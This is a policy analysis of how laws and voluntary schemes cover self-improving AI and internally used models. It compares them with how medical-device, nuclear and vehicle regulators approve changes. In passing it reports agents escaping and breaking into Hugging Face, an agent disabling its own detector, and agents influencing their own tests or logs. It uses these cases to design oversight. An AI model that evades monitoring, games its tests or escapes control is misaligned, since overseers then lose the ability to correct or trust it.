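The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The duties therefore also cover an internal model if it comes from the same pretraining run as one already on sale in Europe. This rule does not extend the duties to a model from a new pretraining run, and the strongest internal models are likely to come from new runs.

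#### Updates

Signatories to the code explain in a Model Report why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to think that a change has seriously weakened this explanation. The change could be further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. They must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model. They must also update the reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

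This rule suits self-improving systems better than one that covers only retraining. An agent such as ELITE, which gained 25 points on a software test while its underlying model stayed the same, could need a new assessment. The developer also has to describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the report should show where the model has been used on its successors. However, the developer judges whether each change matters enough to require a new report, so a permission rule that weakens by half a percentage point per update might never trigger one.

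The Act allows a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to go on learning after its assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and documented them. Any other substantial modification requires a new assessment. These rules would suit a system whose updates stay within known limits, but nobody can specify in advance what a more capable successor will do. An amendment this summer postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

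#### Incidents and penalties

Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it isn't always clear which incidents count. The Act's definition covers malfunctions of an "AI system" that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days for a first report.

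OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The company also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends interpreting the EU AI Act's reporting duty according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

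The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model withdrawn from the European market, though this would have little effect on a model the company never intended to sell.

### California

California's SB 53 is the clearest law on internal use. Its full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model initially trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then trained further in rounds of 5 × 10²⁴, would pass the threshold in the fifth of those rounds. Changes to an agent's memory, skills or instructions don't count, because they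 involve no training.

SB 53 addresses loss of control, though it doesn't mention self-improvement. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Under the law, one way this could happen is for a model to evade the control of its developer or user.

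#### What developers must do about internal models

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover the internal use of models and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also explain how it deals with models that get around oversight, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company.

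The developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a recurring duty, normally due every three months, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, according to Plural, a site that tracks legislation. State officials can therefore learn about a model such as Anthropic's Model 2 before the public does, but outside researchers can't check what the officials were told.

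The law lets the developer choose the assessment method, so a company could comply by using a weak test and accurately summarising the reassuring result. Because the law refers to "any assessment", a company that does fewer assessments may also have less to report. The framework limits this risk, since a company that promised to assess every strong internal model would break the law if it skipped one.

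This power to enforce a company's own promises is valuable, but it gives developers a reason to be vague. They must follow their published frameworks, and a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Developers would have less reason to be vague if the law specified the minimum that an assessment of internal use must contain.

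#### Changes and incidents in California

A developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so internal updates would not require a report, no matter how many there are. The developer defines in its framework how much change counts as substantial.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can trigger the duty without an injury, but only if it uses the deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face physically injured nobody, so under these definitions a developer might not have to report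 a similar escape and intrusion, although few events would be more relevant to the safety of a self-improving system.

The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's Attorney General enforces the law, which also protects whistleblowers (California Legislature, 2025). Whistleblowers could be important when the evidence is inside the company. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million.

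### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments removed the legislature's original ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the law now relies mainly on disclosure and on developers following their own published frameworks.

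Two of the differences between the New York and California laws could matter for self-improvement. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and an agent can do a lot in the 12 days between those deadlines. The New York Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It could use that power to clarify when an internal update requires a new assessment, if the act's wording allows it.

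New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a model doesn't have to be on sale there to be covered. Enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

### The White House's voluntary schemes

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of safety tests, which could include tests for self-replication. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

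On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new order creating a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. The review comes too late to affect what a model has already done inside the company, and it doesn't cover models that are never released. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't check whether the tests cover loss of control.

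The government can also use other powers against a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies can't plan for such a power as they can for a written threshold, because they don't know in advance what will trigger it.

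#### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's term for AI. It describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
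- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The words "during training" make the accord more relevant to self-improvement than the June order. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which does not mention recursive self-improvement or specify when a changed model needs a new assessment. It is also unclear whether a finished model that does research inside the company counts as in training or in deployment. A careful company would apply the accord to such a model, but another could decide that it is in neither stage.

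The companies agreed dates for these commitments in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

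Under these deadlines, an auditor may start work a month before the company has any minimum standards for it to check. Because the company will write those standards itself, even a strict audit could confirm only that the company meets a weak standard. The auditor's qualifications are also undecided. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a requirement to use it.

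Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Management standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that use it assign responsibility for risks and identify, measure and manage them throughout a system's life. They should also have a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The framework has no specific provisions on self-improvement, and NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI doesn't include loss of control among its 12 categories of risk.

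ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Companies can pay an accredited firm to certify that they meet it. The standard is general enough to cover internal systems, and a certified organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. This trigger is broader than California's because it doesn't depend on deployment.

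The certificate's weakness is that the certifier examines the company's management process and not the safety of a particular model. The company defines which of its activities the certificate covers, decides which changes are significant and sets its own risk criteria, so it could follow the process correctly and still accept a dangerous update. The usual penalty for not following the process is loss of the certificate.

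These standards can gain some legal force through SB 53. The California law requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards. If a developer wrote the ISO rule on significant changes into its framework, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. Enforcement would be much harder if the framework described the standard only in general terms.

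### China

A national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China thus included this danger in official guidance before most Western governments had put it into law.

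The framework is guidance for developers, service providers and users, and carries no penalties of its own. It recommends managing risks throughout a system's life but does not specifically require a self-modified system to pass a new assessment before it builds a successor. China's 2023 rules for generative AI are binding, but they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. An internal research model would normally be exempt.

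### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Self-improvement or loss of control | Internal use | New assessment after a change | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Both | Disputed, unless the model shares its pretraining run with a marketed one | Yes, if the change seriously weakens the case for safety | Commission; up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control | Yes | Public report only if a third party gets the model; otherwise the developer's framework decides | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
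| New York, RAISE Act | Loss of control | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar to California, subject to new state rules | State authorities, from January 2027 |
| US order, June 2026 | Unknown, as the details are secret | No | Unknown | None under the voluntary framework |
| White House accord | Alignment and unintended hacking | During training; otherwise unclear | No stated rule | None |
| NIST framework | Neither specifically | Yes, if the company chooses | General advice to keep reviewing risks | None |
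| ISO/IEC 42001 | Neither specifically | Yes, if the certificate covers it | Yes, after significant changes | Loss of the certificate |
| China's framework | Loss of control | Yes, as guidance | No specific rule | None |

The systems that rewrite themselves most often are largely outside the binding rules. A small company could build a self-improving agent on another company's model without using 10²⁶ operations or earning $500 million. Its supplier would have duties for the model but might know nothing about the agent's memory, tools or improvement procedure. Exempting the small company is reasonable if the agent is a coding assistant in an isolated test environment, but harder to justify if the agent can copy itself, buy computing power and keep improving.

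### An unreleased model that runs experiments for three months

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finishes a model on 1 September 2026, after a new pretraining run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Until 30 November, the model designs and runs training experiments, and the company uses the results in its next model. Nobody outside the company uses the first model, and there is no reportable incident.

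Only California clearly requires anything of the company. The company must publish and follow a framework that covers internal use. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. If it sent its previous summary on 31 August and reports every three months, the next one is due on 30 November, when the experiments end. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before starting the experiments, and the law gives the state no specific power to stop them because the assessment is poor.

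The EU may require more, depending on how the AI Office interprets internal use. If the research is essential to a product sold in Europe, the company has to assess the systemic risks and secure the model. If the office treats the model as pure research, these duties apply only to a later model that goes on the market. The assessment of that later model should consider how AI contributed to its development, but the experiments will be over by then.

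New York can't enforce anything before January. The June order doesn't apply because the model isn't being released. A signatory to the White House accord has promised to monitor its models during training, but nobody can penalise it for leaving out this model. The agreed dates also all fall after the experiments end. NIST's framework and China's guidance impose no legal duty. An ISO certificate could require a new risk assessment if it covers the company's internal research. A developer's own policy, such as Anthropic's, may require a published analysis, but only if the company decides that the model meets the policy's criteria.

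The results change little if the model improves itself during the three months. Suppose it gets a new version every week, and the thirteenth is much more capable than the first. Unless the company's framework or certificate requires otherwise, California's deadline stays the same and no outside authority has to approve any version. A legal duty to assess the model when internal use begins would help with the first version, but the later ones would need a rule about accumulated change.

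### Amodei's proposals for Congress

Amodei's principles come closest to filling this gap. In June, he called for compulsory testing for risks that included loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November proposals go further because they would apply before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally.

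The other proposals would give that assessment some force. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them:

- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have employee-like access.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help improve the next one.
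- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Under these rules, the developer in the example would have to produce an assessment on 1 September. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the model out of capabilities research until 31 October at the earliest and 30 November, the end of the example, at the latest. Safety and security staff could use the model during the wait.

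The law's reach depends on what "significantly more capable" means. If each weekly version is 3% better than the last on some agreed scale, no single version looks like a major advance, but after 13 versions the total gain is about 47% (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47). The law should compare each version with the last one that outsiders reviewed, and count gains from tools and instructions as well as from training. Otherwise companies would have a reason to split one large advance into many small ones.

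Häggström's objection to Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies less strongly to a compulsory wait several times as long. It would also help if regulators could extend the wait for a model when a test reveals a problem, because a wait that ends automatically would give the company little reason to fix the problem first.

The power to block internal training would be the largest change from current law and the hardest to use well. An agency could delay a company by months by blocking a harmless run, or it might approve everything because it lacks the staff to understand the evidence. Giving the power to licensed private testers would ease the shortage of experts, but Congress would have to prevent companies from choosing the most lenient tester.

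#### Federal law and the states

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state rules on frontier AI only where a federal law already covers the same specific point. Both want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Liability would help with self-improving AI because a regulator can't foresee every way an update might fail.

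A September draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on self-improvement would depend on whether the power to block models covered their use within companies. If it covered only releases, the bill could remove California's duty to report on internal models without replacing it. The developer in the example would then have fewer obligations than it has today.

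#### Measuring self-improvement

OpenAI has proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, measure recursive self-improvement. This would be useful because companies currently choose their own measures and baselines. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan reads like a list of obligations, although its steps must be done in order and have prerequisites that the plan doesn't state.

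That criticism applies to this measurement. The centre would first need the companies' internal records, including when each model entered internal use, how much computing power went into research and what people did without AI. It would then need an agreed way to estimate how much progress would have occurred without AI. METR had much of this information about Anthropic and still couldn't confidently determine AI's share of the speed-up. Congress could start by requiring the records in a common format, which would be useful even before experts agree on how to calculate the acceleration factor.

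### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the requirement as protection against catastrophic harm. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

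The bill is not yet law. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new Congress begins in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (26 November 2026).

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises kill-switch proposals for leaving it unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. The switch's target is especially hard to define for a self-improving system, because copies and descendants of the current version may keep running.

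OpenAI missed a snapshot when it shut down the model family behind the Hugging Face intrusion, even though it controlled the computers involved. A government order would not have helped it find the snapshot any faster. For the law to work, developers would need to keep an up-to-date record of every copy and descendant of their models, and practise shutting them down.

A shutdown power is also useful only after someone recognises an emergency, which took OpenAI nearly eight weeks in the Hugging Face case. The bill would therefore be a useful last safeguard, but it can't replace an assessment at the start of internal use. It might even do harm if companies ran riskier experiments because a switch existed.

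### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

National rules can also push risky research to other countries, or make governments reluctant to act alone. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

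The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States, China and the EU. But it decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. A text that all members could sign might be no more specific than the White House accord. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain may ask others to accept rules it hasn't yet put into its own law.

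Governments could agree on disclosure more easily than on a limit to how fast AI develops. Each government could require its developers to report when a model starts doing a large share of the research on its successor, and governments could then share warnings about serious incidents with each other. This would not require anyone to reveal training methods or any country to slow down first. A later agreement to pause would need this information anyway, because a government can't respond to a rival's internal model if it doesn't know the model exists.

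The compact would need a stricter definition of "human control." Otherwise, a company could claim human control because an employee approves each new model after reading a summary written by the previous model. The compact could require the people who approve an update to have enough time to examine it, evidence from sources other than the system, and the authority to reject it.

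## How medicine, nuclear power and vehicles approve changes

Regulators of medical devices, nuclear plants and vehicles already deal with products that change after approval. Reviewing every change would delay useful repairs, but without any review a safe product could gradually become dangerous. Their rules each specify which changes a company may make on its own.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

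The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and again before any change that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its software would need one review after another. The law therefore lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also lists in its note on the August 2025 version:

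- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and what results each change must achieve;
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

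One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original version's. The FDA gives no numbers, but if the original detected 90% of emergencies and the margin were two percentage points, no later version could detect less than 88%. If each version were instead compared with the previous one, five updates could lower the figure to 80%.

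In a second scenario, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add this to the device's approved uses, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA also describes ventilator software whose manufacturer made a change that was in its plan but had to score the results against a different reference standard. This update also needs a new submission, because changing the test takes it outside the plan.

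If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Departing from an approved plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

Several of these recommendations would suit self-improving AI. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the software, and to compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version. It will consider plans for fully automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. The guidance is weaker on rollback, where the FDA only asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version.

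### Nuclear plants: deciding which changes need permission

The operator of a US nuclear plant has to maintain a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows why it is safe. A federal regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator can depart from that description without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment. Otherwise it applies eight criteria, and it needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

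- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety case relies on.

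If none of these applies, the operator can go ahead. It must write down why the change needed no amendment and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The last criterion is the most useful for self-improving AI, because it protects the method of judging safety as well as the plant. It exempts changes to a method that give conservative or "essentially the same" results. In comments on draft guidance published by the NRC, a reviewer suggested the example of an operator moving a calculation from a mainframe to a workstation. The results always differ by less than 1%, which is within the calculation's margin of error, so they count as essentially the same. An operator that switches to a different method needs an amendment unless the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use.

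An AI developer could apply the same distinction to its tests. Running the tests on faster computers would be a minor change if saved versions of the system still got the same scores. Replacing a human judge with an AI judge would be a new method.

A series of minimal increases could add up, because the rule has the operator compare each change with the updated safety report, which includes the effects of earlier changes made under the same rule. This weakness matters more for a system that changes often. The rule doesn't define "minimal" with a number, but if each change raised the frequency of an accident by 1%, fifty changes would raise it by 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). The fixed limits on the barriers would still apply, but accident frequency could rise without breaching them.

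A newer counterpart avoids part of this problem. One criterion in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, a copy of the rule's text, requires an operator to get an amendment if a change would make a sequence of events "risk significant" when it wasn't before. The criterion depends on the level the risk has reached, so an operator gains less by splitting one large change into many small ones.

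### Vehicles: certifying the update process

Carmakers can send new software to millions of vehicles overnight. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), or UN Regulation 156 in English, requires them to get two approvals. The first is a certificate for the manufacturer's software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The second is approval for each type of vehicle, for which the authority tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what it documented.

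The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance, and the authority then decides whether new checks are necessary. For a self-improving system, the equivalent would be a duty to report every change in the improvement procedure.

UL Solutions, a testing company, uses steering software as an example. The manufacturer gives the software an identifier that begins with "RX79", after the UN regulation on steering, followed by a version number. Before an update, the manufacturer has to work out which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with them, and which other systems it could affect. The manufacturer also has to determine whether the update adds to or changes the functions of the vehicle that the authority approved, and whether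 the old test results still apply.

If the update affects the vehicle's approved performance or documentation, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept the change, require another test report or refuse approval. When an update leads to a new or extended approval, the software gets a new identifier. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle and compare it with the manufacturer's register. Few AI developers could currently trace an agent's tools and memory this precisely.

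*UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's English copy, requires the manufacturer to ensure that a vehicle can return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This clause doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle steer badly. A self-improving agent mainly needs protection against this second kind of failure.

Two approvals can also divide responsibility. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority issued the certificate and another's approved the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and Germany proposed that one authority do both. A British comment on the proposal warned of huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. The case for a single reviewer is stronger for self-improving AI, because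 a fault in the improvement procedure may show up only in the agents it produces.

| Rule | Who first judges a change | Compared with | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA approved | The original and the last version | New submission |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant's operator | The safety report, including earlier changes | Licence amendment before the change |
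| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer, using a certified process | The approved vehicle type | Notice to the authority, which may require tests or refuse |

### A change plan for a coding agent

The FDA's plan is the easiest of the three to adapt, because it already covers software that learns. The draft below is for an agent that fixes bugs in one company's internal software and rewrites its own tools, such as the programs it uses to search and edit files. The agent works in an isolated environment, and its underlying language model never changes. The numbers are illustrative.

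| Part of the plan | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Repair, speed up or remove a tool, or add one that needs no new permission |
| Permissions | No violations in 3,000 hidden tasks |
| Harmful requests | With 95% confidence, a refusal rate no more than one percentage point below the original version's, on 2,000 requests |
| Skill | No significant loss compared with the original or the last version |
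| Combined effects | All tests use the complete agent, with its current tools, memory and instructions |
| Expiry | After 20 accepted updates or 30 days, whichever comes first |

Passing the permission test would show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. Such a strict test also rejects good updates. A version that breaks a rule only once in 5,000 tasks would fail about 45% of the time. The developer could allow one or two violations to reject fewer good updates, but would then need more tasks to establish the same limit.

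The margin for harmful requests determines how many requests the developer needs to test. If the original agent refuses 99% of them and the developer tests each version on only 300, the uncertainty is about 1.3 points, treating the two sets of results as independent. That is more than the margin, so even an update that scored exactly as well as the original couldn't pass. With 2,000 requests, the uncertainty falls to about half a point, and an update that changes nothing passes about 94% of the time.

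The combined test addresses the FDA's concern about how changes affect one another. One new tool might read configuration files that contain passwords, and another might send error reports to a different team. Each is harmless alone, but together they could leak the passwords. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, so testing the whole agent is more practical than testing every combination.

#### Rollback

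The system around the agent, which the agent can't change, would trigger a rollback if it detected a permission violation in real use, a gap in the logs or a failed safety test. It would restore the most recent version that still passes every test, which may not be the previous one, along with that version's tools, memory and instructions. It would also quarantine any unreviewed code written by the withdrawn versions. Updates would stop until a person outside the agent's team had found the cause and approved a restart.

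#### Changes that always need a new assessment

Some changes would fall outside the plan however well the new version scored:

- any change to the tests, the judge, the acceptance limits, the logs or the rollback system;
- any change to the improvement procedure, including how it proposes and selects updates;
- a new permission, or access to another computer or network;
- a new or retrained language model;
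- a new purpose, including letting other agents use the tools or training a model on the agent's work;
- a significant new ability that the plan did not anticipate.

The last item goes further than the FDA's example. The maker of the patient monitor needed a new submission because it wanted to market the new ability. But an agent that becomes good at breaking into computers is more dangerous even if its developer has no plans to use that skill. The developer could treat any rise of more than ten points on a skill test as a warning sign. ELITE's gain of about 25 points would have exceeded that threshold.

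Distinguishing tools from tests will cause the most trouble. The plan clearly permits the agent to speed up its file search by storing earlier results. Skipping slow tests to speed up its test-running tool also looks like a speed improvement, but the improvement procedure may rely on that tool's results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled its detector with a similar edit. Before approving the plan, a reviewer should list every tool whose output reaches a test or a log, and the developer should prevent the agent from editing those tools.

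The FDA approves a plan before the manufacturer can use it. An AI developer would have no comparable agency to approve its plan, so it would need approval from at least a senior officer outside the team, as for other changes to an improvement procedure, and preferably from an outside reviewer.

### Where the comparison fails

The FDA can require every update to a medical device to stay within the device's intended use because that use is narrow, such as reading chest X-rays. "Writing code" is a much looser limit, since code can control almost anything connected to a computer. Isolating a coding agent limits what it can reach, but the agent becomes useful only when someone uses its code outside the isolated environment.

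The nuclear rule also depends on knowing how a plant can fail. An operator can judge whether a change makes a new type of accident possible because the safety report already analyses the known types. AI developers have much shorter lists of known failures, and recent incidents have shown gaps in them. With so little to compare against, an assessor could reasonably conclude that almost any change might cause a new type of failure, or could miss a new type completely.

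Even for known failures, developers lack the data to recognise a "minimal increase". Suppose an agent causes a serious fault once in 10,000 tasks, and an update makes such faults 10% more common. The developer would need about 13 million test tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. A nuclear operator can draw on engineering models and years of records for pumps and valves that change little, whereas an agent's record becomes less relevant with every update.

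These rules also depend on changes coming slowly. AIDE² improved itself seven times in eight days. At that rate, an agent would make about 640 changes in the 24 months that can pass between a nuclear operator's reports, and about 960 during a three-year vehicle certificate.

The most serious difference is that a self-improving AI system could influence its own test, which a ventilator can't do. The FDA worries about manufacturers learning too much from test data they reuse, and the vehicle rule guards against tampering with updates. Neither addresses a product that proposes its own changes, helps write the tests and may recognise when it is being tested.

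The FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, a camera broke. But the exception can become a loophole if a coding agent investigates its own failures, because it may keep blaming the test. An unsafe agent with a 5% chance of passing by luck has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. In the draft plan, only a person outside the team should be able to authorise a retest.

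### Keeping the form but tightening the limits

A supporter of change plans can reply that these differences affect a plan's limits but not its basic form. The developer would still list the permitted changes in advance, test each one against fixed limits, and stop when a change falls outside them. A faster system would need a plan that expires sooner, and a system with unfamiliar failures would need a shorter list of permitted changes. If small increases in risk are too hard to measure, the developer can cap the total risk, as the newer nuclear rule partly does.

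This is a good reply for small agents. The draft plan already counts updates as well as days, so a faster agent reaches the next full review sooner. Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, and the unchanging language model limits how far the agent's abilities can grow. But tighter limits mean more work for reviewers. If half of AIDE²'s updates had fallen outside the plan and each had taken one reviewer two days, the reviews would have taken seven of the eight days. Developers would be tempted to permit more kinds of changes to reduce the backlog.

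Tighter limits don't help when the agent can influence the measurement. Requiring 30,000 clean tasks instead of 3,000 gives no extra protection if the agent writes the log that records violations, so the developer should protect the log. The nuclear rule also makes an exception for new methods that give essentially the same results as the old ones. The developer should drop that exception when the agent proposes the new method, because the old and new judges might agree on 99% of cases, with all the hidden sabotage in the remaining 1%.

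The reply is much weaker for AI research automation, where the next version is a newly trained model whose abilities nobody can list in advance. A change plan could cover smaller updates between generations, such as new tools, revised instructions or limited further training. No plan specific enough to be useful would cover the successor itself, so the developer would have to assess it as a new product.
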